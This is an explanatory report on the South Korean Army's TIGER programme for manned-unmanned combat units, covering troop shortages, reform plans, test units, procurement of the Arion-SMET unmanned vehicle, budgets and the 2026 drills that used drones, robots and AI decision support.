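# The South Korean Army's TIGER programme for manned-unmanned combat units

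## What the ministry and the Army set out to do

Army TIGER is the South Korean Army's programme to turn its infantry and armoured units into networked formations, in which soldiers fight alongside drones, ground robots and artificial intelligence (AI) tools. The Army began the programme in 2018, presented it to the public in October 2019 as Army TIGER 4.0, and by February 2026 was using the name Army TIGER+ for an expanded version. It wants to convert all of its combat brigades by 2040. The programme serves a policy set by the Ministry of National Defense, which the ministry named Defense Innovation 4.0 in 2022.

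The programme is based on manned-unmanned teaming, in which soldiers and crewed vehicles operate with drones and ground robots as one force under shared command. In a February 2026 drill in Gyeonggi Province, for example, The Phnom Penh Post reported that reconnaissance drones first sent back live footage of suspected enemy positions. Four-legged robots and bomb-disposal robots then searched the ground for mines. An armoured vehicle with remotely fired weapons followed, along with an engineer vehicle that cleared a lane for the rest of the column. People commanded the attack and rode in the vehicles, while unmanned machines entered the most dangerous ground first.

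### Fewer soldiers, wider sectors, older equipment

South Korea drafts able-bodied men, now mostly for 18 months, and it has the lowest fertility rate in the world. Kim (2025), in *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years*, reported ministry figures of 450,000 active troops, down from about 690,000 in the early 2000s. The ministry considered this 50,000 too few to maintain readiness, and non-commissioned officers made up about 21,000 of the shortfall. It estimated North Korea's active forces at about 1.2 million.

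Some of the decline was deliberate. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) set out a plan to cut standing troops to 500,000 by 2022, with the Army taking the whole reduction and ending at around 365,000. According to *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026), the forces then kept shrinking past the target, and in 2023 the government repealed the law that required 500,000 full-time troops. The table shows the troop numbers beside the ministry's count, as given by Park, of men aged 20, the age at which most conscripts enlist.

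| Year | Active troops | Men aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 563,000 | 332,000 |
| 2022 | 500,000 (2018 plan) | 257,000 |
| 2025 | 450,000 | 230,000 |
| 2035 | – | 228,000 (projected) |
| 2043 | – | 120,000 (projected) |

On these numbers, the pool barely changes between 2025 and 2035, then falls by almost half in eight years. The head of the agency that runs the draft told the National Assembly in October 2026 that the plunge would come after 2037. So the Army has perhaps a decade of fairly steady intake to convert its units, and its 2040 deadline falls in the middle of the next drop.

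Figures in the press often look inconsistent, mainly because they count different people. *64년 만의 병 계급 대수술…'3계급 전환'·병력 50만 구조로 간다* (오, 2026) reported in June 2026 that total troop strength would fall from 560,000 to 500,000. Those totals cover all defence personnel, including civilian staff and standing reservists. The active forces number about 450,000, and the ministry wants to cut them by about 100,000 by 2040 (NewsTomato, *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수*, 2026). Today's total of 560,000 is also easy to confuse with the active strength of 2019, which was almost the same.

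The projections for young men cover all available 20-year-olds, as 송 (2026) points out in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*. The number who can serve as conscripts is lower, because some men fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers.

One pair of official figures shows the decline clearly enough but is less suitable for calculations than the table. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back warned in April 2026 that the number of conscripts would fall from 220,000 to around 160,000, and based this on 118,000 births in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). The births must be boys only, since boys born in 2023 turn 20 in 2043, when the ministry expects a pool of 120,000. But 118,000 boys can't supply 160,000 recruits a year, so the minister was probably counting all the conscripts in uniform at one time.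 Even then, 220,000 is well below the 270,000 implied by the ministry's statement that enlisted soldiers make up 60% of the active forces.

A smaller Army also has to defend the same territory. Kim (2024), of the Korea Military Academy, writes that Army TIGER is partly a response to wider operational areas for units at each level and a growing number of tasks.

The Army was also worried about its equipment. GBP's *ROKA Unveils Korea Army Tiger 4.0* (2019) described the Army as a "2.5 generation" force that relied on manpower. Delays to new weapons were widening the gap between the Army and the joint force South Korea wanted to build.

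### From TIGER 4.0 to TIGER+

General Gyuha Kim, the Army's chief of staff, gave the 2018 starting date in a speech in Honolulu in May 2026, which Johnson (2026) summarised in *ROK Army highlights transformation and allied collaboration during LANPAC 2026*. The public first saw the programme at ADEX, the Seoul arms fair, in October 2019. At the time, both GBP and Shephard Media's *ADEX 2019* (2019) reported that TIGER stood for "Transformative Innovation of Ground forces Enhanced by the 4th industrial Revolution technology". The "4.0" also refers to the fourth industrial revolution, a common label for AI, robotics and related technologies.

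The Phnom Penh Post's 2026 article expands the acronym differently, as "Transformative Innovation for Ground Forces Enhanced by Robotics". The 2019 wording has much better support, though the Post's version fits the letters just as well and suits a programme that has dropped the "4.0".

Under the early plan, the Army would experiment until 2020 with wheeled armoured carriers, prototype network equipment and drones that it had bought or leased, then run trials with two infantry battalions between 2023 and 2025. By September 2021 the Army was holding a brigade-level exercise every month, and that month's exercise used 21 types of new weapon, according to Daum News' *Military unveils plans for AI-powered, agile Army*. Test runs were to begin in 2024, and the Army set up a demonstration brigade for them in June 2022.

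It is unclear what the "plus" in Army TIGER+ adds, but the change seems to be mostly one of emphasis. General Kim described Army TIGER+ as an expanded concept that brings in unmanned aircraft, robotics and AI, though the 2019 plan already included drones and AI. In 2019 the main changes for an infantryman were a wheeled armoured vehicle and better personal equipment. *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) describes Army TIGER+ as sending drones and robots into minefields and rugged terrain before any troops.

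### Mobility, networking, intelligence

The Army designed the programme around the aims of mobility, networking and intelligence, according to Asia Economy's *‘Military Commanders’ Equipped with Artificial Intelligence Coming Soon*.

Mobility mainly means putting the infantry in wheeled armoured vehicles. These carriers also serve as a forward base, with sensors, a remotely controlled gun and a power supply for drones. Wheeled vehicles are faster than tracked ones but cope less well with very rough ground, and South Korea has a lot of mountains. Critics raised this problem in 2021, and the Army answered that its vehicles were advanced enough to make up for the weakness.

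The Army wants to link every vehicle, drone and soldier through satellite, airborne and ground relays. A drone that spots a gun position could then send the location directly to a unit able to hit it, without a chain of radio calls.

Intelligence here means software that interprets sensor data. In the 2019 plan, AI would identify targets and recommend how to strike each one. That task now belongs to the AI decision-support system.

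In *Combat Systems Integrated with Advanced Technologies*, Yang described in December 2021 how the parts would work together. AI analyses a reconnaissance drone's video as it arrives, attack drones suppress the enemy it has found, and soldiers move up in wheeled armoured vehicles. The soldiers use the Warrior Platform, the Army's set of personal weapons, protection and communications equipment.

The network is the most exposed part of this design. 송 (2026), in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*, notes that jamming or a cyberattack on a control station can stop an unmanned system from working even when the machine is undamaged. If the network fails, a wheeled carrier can still carry infantry, but a remotely driven robot may be useless.

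Officials have worded the 2040 goal in different ways. In 2021 an Army official expected the whole Army to be at ease with the new way of fighting "as early as 2040", which makes 2040 the earliest date. 2040 later became a deadline. In August 2022, Grevatt reported in *RoK Army sets up ‘Army Tiger Demonstration Brigade' to lead AI integration* that the Army would bring the demonstration brigade into operation in 2025 and then gradually convert all combat brigades by 2040. The ministry made the plan conditional on successful combat trials, a condition that later accounts tend to leave out.

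Kim of the Korea Military Academy has a more basic objection. He argues that the Army started from a list of capabilities it ought to own, when it should have started from the enemy's threat, and that this left the plan without a firm logical basis.

### The programme's place in Defense Innovation 4.0

Army TIGER is four years older than the ministry plan it now belongs to. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Innovation 4.0*, a set of pages on its website, the 2022 plan was South Korea's fourth major defence overhaul, after those of 1988, 1998 and 2006. That is one reason for the "4.0"; the other is again the fourth industrial revolution. The plan covers much more than the Army's brigades:

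- the response to North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles
- military strategy and operating concepts
- advanced core forces, including AI-based unmanned systems
- military structure, education and training
- research, development and procurement

The ministry sets the direction and timetable for all the services, and the Army runs Army TIGER as its share of the work. The Army also has its own vision document, Army Vision 2050. In a study with Army Headquarters, the Asan Institute for Policy Studies (아산정책연구원) treated Army Vision 2050 and Defense Innovation 4.0 together as the official picture of the future Army. The institute recommended adding cyber, space and electronic-warfare units to Army TIGER brigades.

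The Ministry of National Defense laid out three stages for manned-unmanned forces. The first is remote control, the second is trials of automation, and the third covers both the spread of semi-automated systems and the move to full automation. The third stage is broad, because a robot that follows a route under supervision is much less automated than one that needs no operator. The ministry's list gives no dates and doesn't define full automation, so it's unclear whether a person would still approve each use of force.

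Each service is to introduce the machines in a similar way. It will try them out in pilot units, work out what it needs, correct the faults and validate the result before extending them to all units. The Ministry of National Defense set three time horizons for the whole plan: short-term to 2027, mid-term to 2032 and long-term to 2040.

The Ministry of National Defense expected the new structure to "resolve the problem of manpower shortage" and to minimise wartime casualties. The casualty argument is straightforward, since a robot that hits a mine does so in place of a person. The manpower argument is weaker. 송 points out that unmanned systems still need people to control and repair them, interpret their data and maintain their communications, so adding drones does not reduce personnel needs proportionally. Many of those jobs also take longer to learn than the 18 months a conscript serves.

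### What became of the plan under President Lee

The ministry's vocabulary changed soon after Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025. At a review meeting that November, it spoke of "defense AX", short for AI transformation. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), officials had also been discussing how to demonstrate AI-based manned-unmanned teaming, and they planned an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders in the field. Ahn told the meeting that AI was "no longer optional". *Defense minister calls for AI-driven military overhaul to meet shifting war paradigm* (Jeon, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Ahn was calling for a smart, elite military and for a redesign of personnel, units and capabilities together.

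The name Defense Innovation 4.0 still appears in a January journal paper, *Strategies for Constructing, Connecting, and Securing Battlefield Data* (2026), and in Hwang's April article, which places the Army's work on support robots under that plan. It is unclear whether the ministry has formally closed the plan, but in practice a new reform is replacing it.

Ahn presented that reform to Lee on 5 August 2026. The ministry still wants forces built around AI-based manned-unmanned combat systems by 2040, but the intermediate steps are different. Troop numbers would fall in three five-year stages, the first ending in 2030, because earlier reforms had cut them too abruptly. Enlisted soldiers would drop from 60% of the active forces to 37%, and officers and non-commissioned officers would make up the rest. AI-based surveillance would help reduce the front-line guard force from about 22,000 to 6,000.

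The ministry also wants about 30 times as many drones by 2040. It has not published the current number or the 2040 number, so the target is hard to judge.

In early September, most of this was still a proposal. The ministry was still drafting the plan, which needed review by a defence reform committee and then the president's approval. President Lee backed the direction in his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October, which NewsTomato's *이 대통령 "선택적 모병제 통해 간부 중심 전환"(전문)* (2026) printed in full. He promised to advance AI and manned-unmanned systems and to reorganise the forces to fit them.

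The biggest change for Army TIGER may be in who operates the machines. Lee proposes "selective enlistment", which would let young men choose between 10 months as an ordinary conscript and 36 months as a better-paid non-commissioned officer. Ahn wants about 50,000 technical specialists who can handle advanced weapons. This partly answers the objection that robots need skilled people, if enough recruits choose the longer term. The presidential office intends to publish the details by the end of 2026 and start the system in 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행”*.

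## Forming, equipping and paying for the units

### The demonstration brigade

The Army placed its demonstration brigade in the 25th Infantry Division in Yangju, north of Seoul, with the division's 70th Regiment as the pilot unit. According to Yang's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*, the ministry wanted the brigade to combine control vehicles, unmanned combat vehicles, attack helicopters and drones, and to test their combined attack power and survivability.

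The brigade's early equipment was more modest. In January 2023 it finished a two-week exercise with the US 2nd Infantry Division at Mugeonri, a training ground in Paju. More than 800 soldiers took part, and the Americans brought Strykers, their eight-wheeled armoured vehicles. Stars and Stripes (2023), citing the ministry's news release, listed the Korean brigade's equipment as K808 wheeled armoured vehicles, surveillance drones and Raybolt anti-tank missiles. The list included no ground robots. Apart from the drones, the brigade was much like the Stryker unit it trained with.

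In March 2023 the demonstration brigade contributed wheeled armoured vehicles and reconnaissance drones to a larger exercise at the Army's combat training centre in Inje, Gangwon Province. Asia Economy's *US-ROK Combined Scientific Combat Training... First Participation of US Battalion-Level Unit* reported that a brigade of the 21st Division formed the main body, with a US Stryker battalion attached. The Army replaced the usual four days of continuous fighting with three days of attack and three of defence. The exercise placed heavy demands on the equipment but did not test the demonstration brigade as a unit.

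It is unclear whether the trials planned for 2024 took place, whether the brigade became operational in 2025, or what it does now. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026), an account of the Army's October 2026 exercise, names two newer test units but does not mention the brigade. The brigade may have continued as wheeled infantry while the robot experiments moved elsewhere, but this is a guess.

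### The units of 2026

The Army launched an integrated unmanned combat unit in January 2026. Its six elements cover drones, counter-drone operations, robots, cyber and electromagnetic activities, networks, and support. The cyber and electromagnetic element partly matches what the Asan Institute had recommended for Army TIGER brigades, but the Army has put it in a separate test unit, and there is no space element.

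A much smaller experiment followed on 29 July, when the 11th Maneuver Division set up a mixed squad at Hongcheon, in Gangwon Province, according to Newspim's *육군, 유무인복합분대 실증부대 출범…분대급 첫 무인체계 통합* (2026). Seoul Shinmun's *미래 전장 대비 ‘유무인복합분대 실증부대’* (2026) describes the squad as a combination of soldiers, drones, legged robots and an unmanned vehicle. In the October exercise a mixed squad rode in a K21, a tracked infantry fighting vehicle. The Army has therefore moved the experiment away from the wheeled infantry it began with.

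The Army plans a company-sized trial in 2027 and a battalion-sized one in 2028 (Bahk, 2026, *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*). Army leaders acknowledge that they still have to solve a shortage of operators and integrate the different systems. Both problems get worse as the unit grows. A squad that needs one operator for each machine soon runs out of riflemen, so the Army wants one-to-many control, in which one person supervises several machines.

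The Army also plans to expand its test units to 14 types, though The Straits Times does not list them or give a date. It wants to link an AI centre in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, with the training grounds at Yangpyeong and Mugeonri, and to train its AI systems on data from the units' operations.

### How far the schedule has moved

The Army has published several timetables since 2019, and they don't all measure the same thing. In December 2021, Yang reported that combat experiments would end in 2023 and that two battalion-sized units with wheeled armoured vehicles would run trials in 2024 and 2025. Six months later, at a forum with Korea University, the Army presented a four-stage plan, which the Asan Institute reproduced. The table compares both with the 2019 plan and the current one.

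| Date of plan | What the Army expected |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Trials with two infantry battalions between 2023 and 2025 |
| December 2021 | Experiments finished by 2023, two battalion-sized trial units in 2024 and 2025, then expansion to brigades and divisions |
| June 2022 | Infantry brigade experiments finished by 2025, about 55% of the conversion done by 2030, 95% by 2035 and all of it by 2040 |
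| October 2026 | Mixed squad on trial since July 2026, a company in 2027, a battalion in 2028 |

The 2021 plan was for battalions in wheeled vehicles, whereas the 2028 trial is for a battalion that mixes soldiers with robots, so it is a little unfair to the Army to say that the battalion trial has slipped by three or four years. The demonstration brigade had its wheeled vehicles early, by January 2023. The robots are late, and so is the evidence on how to organise a unit around them.

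The 2030 milestone now looks very tight. If the Army runs its battalion trial in 2028, it will have about two years to act on the results and reach 55% conversion. It is unclear whether the Army still holds to that target.

The Army could also meet that figure without much manned-unmanned teaming, because the 2022 plan began with wheeled vehicles for 12 front-line battalions. It left the network joining all combat platforms, and the manned-unmanned systems for armoured brigades, to the last stage, between 2036 and 2040. An infantry brigade could count as converted long before then. The plan also gave the number of brigades due to receive most kinds of equipment as "00", a common way of masking military figures in South Korea, so outsiders can't check the percentages.

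The same forum paper counted 33 kinds of equipment for an Army TIGER brigade, covering command, intelligence, movement, firepower and protection. They included legged robots, rifle-carrying drones, loitering munitions and a multipurpose unmanned vehicle. Four years later, the unmanned vehicle had only just reached a production contract, and DAPA was still preparing to buy the legged robots.

### Testing prototypes in working units

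The Army is addressing this slowness with an approach it calls "Transformation in Contact". Units try out new technology and tactics in military operating conditions, and the Army refines both based on the results. Previously, troops received a weapon only after its development was complete. The October exercise included 85 advanced systems, among them prototypes and equipment from government and private test projects.

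The main argument for testing early is that ordinary procurement is slow. South Korea takes about 14 years on average to acquire a weapon system, according to *정부, K-드론 키운다…3691억→6015억 '마중물'* (손, 2026). A small drone designed at the start of that period would be out of date by the end. The government wants to exempt more projects from feasibility studies and to shorten one step from the usual eight months to about six. It also plans to raise the project cost that triggers a study from 50 billion won to 100 billion. The shorter step would save only about two months out of 14 years, so most of the gain would have to come from the exemptions or from testing alongside development.

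Early trials also show how soldiers would use a machine, which tests on a track can't. Park Mae-hun, who runs manned-unmanned research at the manufacturer Hanwha Aerospace, made this point in *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026), arguing that there is little reason to use unmanned systems if the Army simply operates as it did before. Hanwha has an interest in more trials, but the argument is sound, and the company's vehicle is a reasonable example. It went through US military testing in late 2023, and South Korea chose a later generation that incorporates feedback from earlier trials.

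There is also a good case for waiting. Prototypes fail, and a unit that spends its training time keeping unfinished machines running has less time to learn to fight. The October exercise used 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types. If each type needs its own controls, spare parts and training, that variety makes the operator shortage worse.

Early testing can also make it harder to hold a fair competition. A firm whose prototype spends a year with soldiers learns things its rival doesn't, and can use them to improve the machine before the formal evaluation. Hyundai Rotem made roughly this complaint when it was competing with Hanwha to supply the Army's unmanned ground vehicle.

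On balance, testing early makes most sense for small drones and software, which are cheap to replace and become outdated quickly. It makes less sense for an armed vehicle that the Army will keep for many years. Even for such a vehicle, the Army needs both a unit trial and a formal acceptance test, because they assess different things.

### Buying the Arion-SMET

The Arion-SMET is a six-wheeled electric unmanned ground vehicle that can scout, carry supplies and casualties, and provide fire support. Hanwha began developing it in 2016 under a civil-military project. It competed with Hyundai Rotem's HR-Sherpa for the Army's order, and the two companies spent months arguing about how DAPA should score them.

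According to 최 (2026), in *한화에어로 vs 현대로템...다목적무인차량 사업자 7월말 선정*, DAPA planned to compare the actual vehicles on range, top speed, payload and remote-control distance. Each company had already given figures for these in its proposal. DAPA decided to cap the scores at those figures, so a vehicle that did better in the test would get no credit for it. Hyundai Rotem wanted the measured results to count. It argued that the cap was unfair because the companies had produced their proposal figures in their own tests under different conditions. Hanwha supported the cap.

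Both positions are defensible. A ceiling holds companies to what they offered, but it also penalises a company that estimated cautiously, and the Army presumably cares most about what the vehicle can actually do.

Hyundai Rotem also complained that Hanwha had taken away one of the two prototypes it had submitted for testing and kept it for more than a year, long enough to improve it. Hanwha replied that it had used the vehicle for outside events and had not tampered with it. Hyundai Rotem boycotted the evaluation, and Hanwha's vehicle went through the performance check alone. Hyundai Rotem returned in early April 2026, as worries about the delay grew.

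최 reported in August that DAPA's committee had chosen Hanwha on 16 July, with a total budget of 49.6 billion won, and that the vehicles would go to Army and Marine Corps infantry units. DAPA signed the production contract on 4 September. A follow-up project worth 500 billion won is at the planning stage, according to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026). That project would be about ten times as large, so the current order is best seen as a large trial purchase.

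The first phase falls just under the present 50-billion-won threshold for a feasibility study, so a higher threshold would not have sped it up. The boycott delayed it. The head of DAPA said in March that the agency would consider penalties for deliberate delay, but none applied to this contest.

The same two companies are the leading contenders to supply the Army's legged robots, and DAPA expects to open bidding in early 2027, according to Edaily's *军 '로봇개' 사업 본격화…현대로템·한화에어로, 또 무인체계 수주전* (2026). If DAPA doesn't settle its scoring rules before then, the same argument could easily start again.

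### When the vehicles will arrive

Press reports give two dates for the vehicle's introduction. On 1 September 최 wrote that the military would field it from 2028. On 17 September, after the contract and a visit to Hanwha's factory, Bahk reported that staged deliveries would begin in 2027. The later report deserves more weight as a guide to first delivery. The two dates are compatible, because a unit has to train operators and set up maintenance before a new vehicle can enter service. Most likely, a first batch will arrive in 2027 and wider use will follow from 2028.

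Even so, the first batch may be small or late in the year, because Hanwha doesn't expect to have an assembly area for the vehicle in its Changwon plant until 2027. The company-sized trial is due that year, so it may have to rely partly on prototypes.

### The 2027 budget

The government's 2027 budget proposal included only 350 million won for the vehicle, 4% of the 8.8 billion DAPA had requested. The headline in Financial News gives 3%. *K방산 키운다더니… 한화에어로 무인차량 예산 97% 칼질* (김, 2026), the Korean version, rounds 350 million down to 300 million in its subheading, which probably explains the difference.

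Yoo Yong-won, an opposition member of the National Assembly's defence committee, obtained the figures from DAPA. They also cover several other unmanned systems.

| Item | DAPA's request (billion won) | Government proposal (billion won) | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle | 8.8 | 0.35 | 4% |
| Rifle-carrying drone | 10.3 | 4.3 | 42% |
| Coastal surveillance drone | 43.4 | 0.24 | 0.6% |
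| Medium-range loitering munition | 40.3 | 38.4 | 95% |

The military plans to buy the loitering munitions abroad, while domestic companies are competing for the other items. Critics concluded that the government was neglecting Korean industry. A more ordinary explanation for the cuts to the two drones is that they missed their performance requirements and the projects fell behind schedule. The critics accept this but consider the cuts excessive.

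That explanation doesn't fit the ground vehicle as well. The military had already rated it fit for combat, according to *수출 정조준"… K방산, 홀대에도 국내 무인전력 수주경쟁* (김, 2026), and Hanwha says the vehicle completed the selection tests without a mechanical failure. The government's reason for the cut is unclear. The late contract may have pushed most of the payments into 2028 and beyond. If so, the small sum is a matter of timing and is little guide to the government's commitment. But the cabinet approved the proposal on 1 September, three days before DAPA signed the contract, so it must have known that the order was close.

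The wider budget doesn't suggest a general retreat from unmanned systems. The government proposed raising investment in manned-unmanned systems from 800 billion won to 1.2 trillion won, according to *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (최, 2026). It set aside 169.9 billion won for robots that detect and remove explosives, a type Hanwha also offers. Still, 1.2 trillion won is only about 1.6% of the 73.3 trillion won defence budget, and it isn't all for the Army.

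On 16 November the National Assembly's defence committee voted to increase the proposed budget by a net 1.42 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나*. About 800 billion won of that was for weapons programmes under DAPA. The committee added money for KF-21 fighters and Apache helicopters but cut funds for loitering drones, one of the few kinds of unmanned weapon that the government had funded almost in full. It is unclear whether the committee restored the ground vehicle's money. The budget still had to pass the full Assembly.

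These figures don't add up to a reliable total for Army TIGER. The money is spread over separate weapons projects, some of which also serve the Marines, and the 1.2 trillion won for manned-unmanned systems covers only one year. Other equipment in the programme, such as the K-CEV combat engineering vehicle, isn't listed by name. Readers can use Yoo's numbers to scrutinise individual items, but not to judge whether the whole conversion is affordable by 2040.

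### Paying for the operators

Training money is growing faster than the drone budget as a whole. The government proposed 601.5 billion won for drones and counter-drone systems in 2027, up from 369.1 billion, 손 reported. Within that, drone training would rise from 35.8 billion won to 88.2 billion, and counter-drone training and operational support from 300 million won to 39.3 billion.

The ministry has promised to train "500,000 drone warriors", and critics now quote the phrase against it when the budget falls short. The number is larger than the whole active force, so the ministry could reach it only by counting conscripts trained over several years or by including reservists.

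Funding also limits what the phrase can mean. The 2027 training budget comes to about 176,000 won for each of the 500,000 people. Five years at that level would provide roughly 880,000 won per person, which has to cover both drones and instruction. Korean-made drones cost about twice as much as comparable Chinese ones, but the military wants domestic models because foreign parts could contain hidden security weaknesses.

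That might pay for basic flying lessons on shared drones, but it is unlikely to produce 500,000 people who can supervise several armed machines at once. The mixed units lack such operators, and the ministry's plan for about 50,000 longer-serving technical specialists looks much more relevant to that shortage.

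## How a mixed unit finds targets, strikes and advances

The Army rehearsed its new way of attacking at the Yangpyeong training ground in February 2026 and again on a larger scale in October. Drones find the enemy, software sorts what they detect, a commander chooses how to strike, and robots cross the dangerous ground before the assault troops. The table shows how the work is divided at each step.

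| Step | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Drones fly over the area and send back live video | Operators control the drones and watch the video |
| Sort | Software picks out people and equipment and labels them friendly or hostile | Operators see the same images |
| Recommend | The AI decision-support system proposes a weapon | Officers review the proposal |
| Decide | – | The battalion commander gives the order |
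| Strike | Loitering munitions dive at their targets | Crews fire mortars and vehicle guns, and operators fire remote weapons |
| Check | A second flight of drones looks for surviving threats | Engineers wait for the result |
| Enter | Robots and unmanned vehicles search for mines and hidden positions | Operators direct them from further back |
| Secure | Drones keep watch overhead | Crewed vehicles advance, then soldiers dismount and take the position |

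No single account covers every step. Reports of the February drill leave out the weapon recommendation, and the October reports leave out the check after the strike.

The Army had already sent machines in first a year earlier, in March 2025, when the 25th Infantry Division, the demonstration brigade's parent division, and US troops rehearsed capturing a weapons site. Two reconnaissance drones scanned the site, drones armed with K2 rifles opened fire, and an uncrewed armoured vehicle then drove in (Hwang, 2025, *Drones, robots take lead in South Korea-US joint drill*). The division called the drill the Army's first field use of unmanned ground vehicles in an outdoor combat scenario.

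The software is mainly meant to shorten the time a commander needs to decide. It also stores the result of each mission as data for the next decision, according to *무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나⋯'AI 지휘통제'가 전쟁의 판 바꾼다* (최, 2026). The manufacturer LIG D&A told 최 that its system had cut the time from detection to engagement to a tenth. But that figure comes from a naval demonstration with four unmanned boats linked to a simulator, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a ground battle with trees, smoke and civilians.

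### The minefield breach of February 2026

On 26 February the Army practised opening a lane through a defended minefield. It was the first live operational training for the K-CEV, an engineering vehicle built on the hull of the K21. The vehicle can run with no one aboard or carry three crew members and four engineers.

Army Recognition's *South Korea deploys new unmanned K-CEV combat engineering vehicle* (2026) gives the fullest account. In the scenario, obstacles and an ambush lay east of a reservoir, and more defenders hid in woods to the west. The Army first launched eight short-range drones, four of which were loitering munitions set to strike as soon as they identified a target. K21s and mortars then fired on the positions the drones had found. A second drone flight checked the damage before the engineers moved.

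The K-CEV then led an unmanned group into the obstacle belt. Its own drone scouted the ground nearby. Meanwhile, its sensors scanned in all directions and sent images to operators in the rear. The software picked out hostile targets, and the operators fired the vehicle's heavy machine gun and automatic grenade launcher at them.

Next, the K-CEV released a bomb-disposal robot to inspect the lane. The robot uses ground-penetrating radar, which can find mines with or without metal. It also carries cutters, grippers and a water jet for disabling explosives, though its job in the drill was to look for mines.

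A K600 Rhino, an engineer tank, then opened the lane. An unmanned reconnaissance vehicle scanned the route ahead, and remote guns and small loitering munitions attacked the remaining defenders. A platoon waited until this was done before driving through to continue the attack. The Rhino normally has a crew of two, so the vehicle that did the heaviest and most dangerous work probably still had people inside.

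The Phnom Penh Post reported that the K-CEV itself cleared the passage. This is possible, since the vehicle can carry a mine plough, but Army Recognition's step-by-step account is more convincing.

The operators were also fairly close to the minefield. Army Recognition puts the K-CEV's remote-control range at just over 1 km with a clear line of sight, and The Phnom Penh Post reports that unmanned operation is limited to visual range. Remote control keeps the crew out of the minefield, but an operator that close is within easy reach of enemy mortars and perhaps in view of the defenders.

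Army Recognition also reports that unmanned breaching is expected to cut breaching time by more than 50%, but it gives no timings from the drill or from a manual breach. The saving is plausible because clearing mines by hand under fire is very slow. However, the new method adds a second drone flight, a robot inspection and another scan of the route, which also take time.

### Reconnaissance and command in October 2026

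The exercise of 14 October focused more on finding targets and choosing weapons. Some of the 19 reconnaissance drones carried multispectral cameras, which record wavelengths the eye can't see and can help reveal camouflage. Others detected radio signals, which can give away a well-hidden unit.

Bahk watched the video reach a command post, where the AI decision-support system recommended firepower for a position a drone had found. Officers reviewed the recommendation, the battalion commander made the final decision, and a 120-millimetre self-propelled mortar fired. Three drones carrying grenades then attacked a simulated group of enemy troops.

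The software on the K-CEV identifies whether a target is an enemy, while this command-post system recommends how to respond. If the vehicle's software mistakes a friendly unit for an enemy, that error can lead the command-post system to recommend a weapon to use against it. The Army has not published error rates for either system, and it is unclear how often officers reject a recommendation.

The Army used the same decision-support system in defence. Sensors detected hostile drones at a distance and the system assessed the threat, according to The Straits Times. A drone command post distinguished the Army's own aircraft from the intruders, which is important with so many friendly drones in the air because a jammer can cut their radio links as well as the enemy's. The Army used a vehicle-mounted jammer first. A K21 then fired at the drones, and a laser called Cheongwang set one alight. The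 Army also used interceptor drones.

Two days later, *South Korean lasers down three drones in Army demo, Hanwha says* (Scanlon, 2026) reported Hanwha Systems' claim that its lasers had shot down three target drones in an Army demonstration, probably the same event. Shooting down three target drones is a fair test of whether the laser works, but stopping dozens arriving together is much harder.

For the advance, drones laid smoke and unmanned vehicles went ahead of the troops to search for threats. The aim was to cross a drone "kill zone", an area that enemy drones watch so closely that anyone crossing it is likely to be attacked. Attack drones struck trenches while mixed teams took the ground on either side of the route. The mixed squad's K21 launched a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its camera.

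Combat engineers then cleared a passage through the minefield while attack drones covered them, so people still entered it before the unmanned lead team did. The lead team crossed ahead of the K2 tanks and K21s, and soldiers got out to fight for the final position. Once the troops held the objective, transport drones brought them ammunition and first-aid kits, and unmanned ground vehicles followed with more supplies.

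### What the Arion-SMET can do on its own

The Arion-SMET, the unmanned ground vehicle that DAPA ordered in September, needs less steering than the K-CEV. An operator can control it from more than 10 km away, and it can do some of the driving itself. 최 described its functions in August:

- It follows a soldier or another vehicle and adjusts the gap to match their speed.
- It drives through points that the operator marks on a map, or reuses a known route to reach a chosen destination.
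- It takes over the driving quickly when the operator needs to watch for targets or fire.
- It warns the operator when the signal weakens, and if the link fails completely it returns along the route it came by.

The last function partly solves the problem of a remotely driven robot losing its network, because a vehicle that retraces its route and returns can be sent out again. But its mission has still failed, and the route may no longer be safe. It is unclear what the vehicle does with its gun while the link is down.

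The Army's version carries a 7.62-millimetre machine gun with cameras that can see up to 5 km by day and 3 km at night. Park Byung-ho, who runs the Hanwha division that makes the vehicle, said its software now takes around 5 seconds to search for a target, track it, assess it and prompt the user to fire, down from about 30. A faster system is worse if it mistakes more civilians for soldiers, and Hanwha gave no accuracy figure with these times.

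In a later article, 최 wrote that the vehicle can operate continuously for about 100 hours on one charge and has a range of 90 km. Covering that distance in 100 hours would mean an average speed below 1 km/h, so the 100-hour figure must assume that the vehicle is mostly stationary and used for surveillance. That would suit a guard post well, but a vehicle advancing with infantry would need charging much sooner.

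### From one operator per machine to several

At one operator per machine, the eight drones launched in February would need roughly a squad to fly them, not counting anyone driving the K-CEV. The October exercise partly demonstrated the one-to-many control the Army wants, with a group of drones flown from a single ground station, but Bahk doesn't say how many drones there were or how many people ran the station.

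According to Army Recognition, the K-CEV trial involved 31 vehicles of 12 kinds and about 150 people, or almost five people per vehicle. That total presumably includes crew and soldiers who fought on foot as well as operators, but the unit doesn't yet appear to save manpower.

One obstacle is that different drones need different controllers. Kim (2026) reported in *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* that the ministry is paying a group led by Samsung SDS to develop a military smartphone that can control drones from several manufacturers. The phone would simplify training and save soldiers from carrying several controllers, but it wouldn't by itself let one soldier fly five drones at once.

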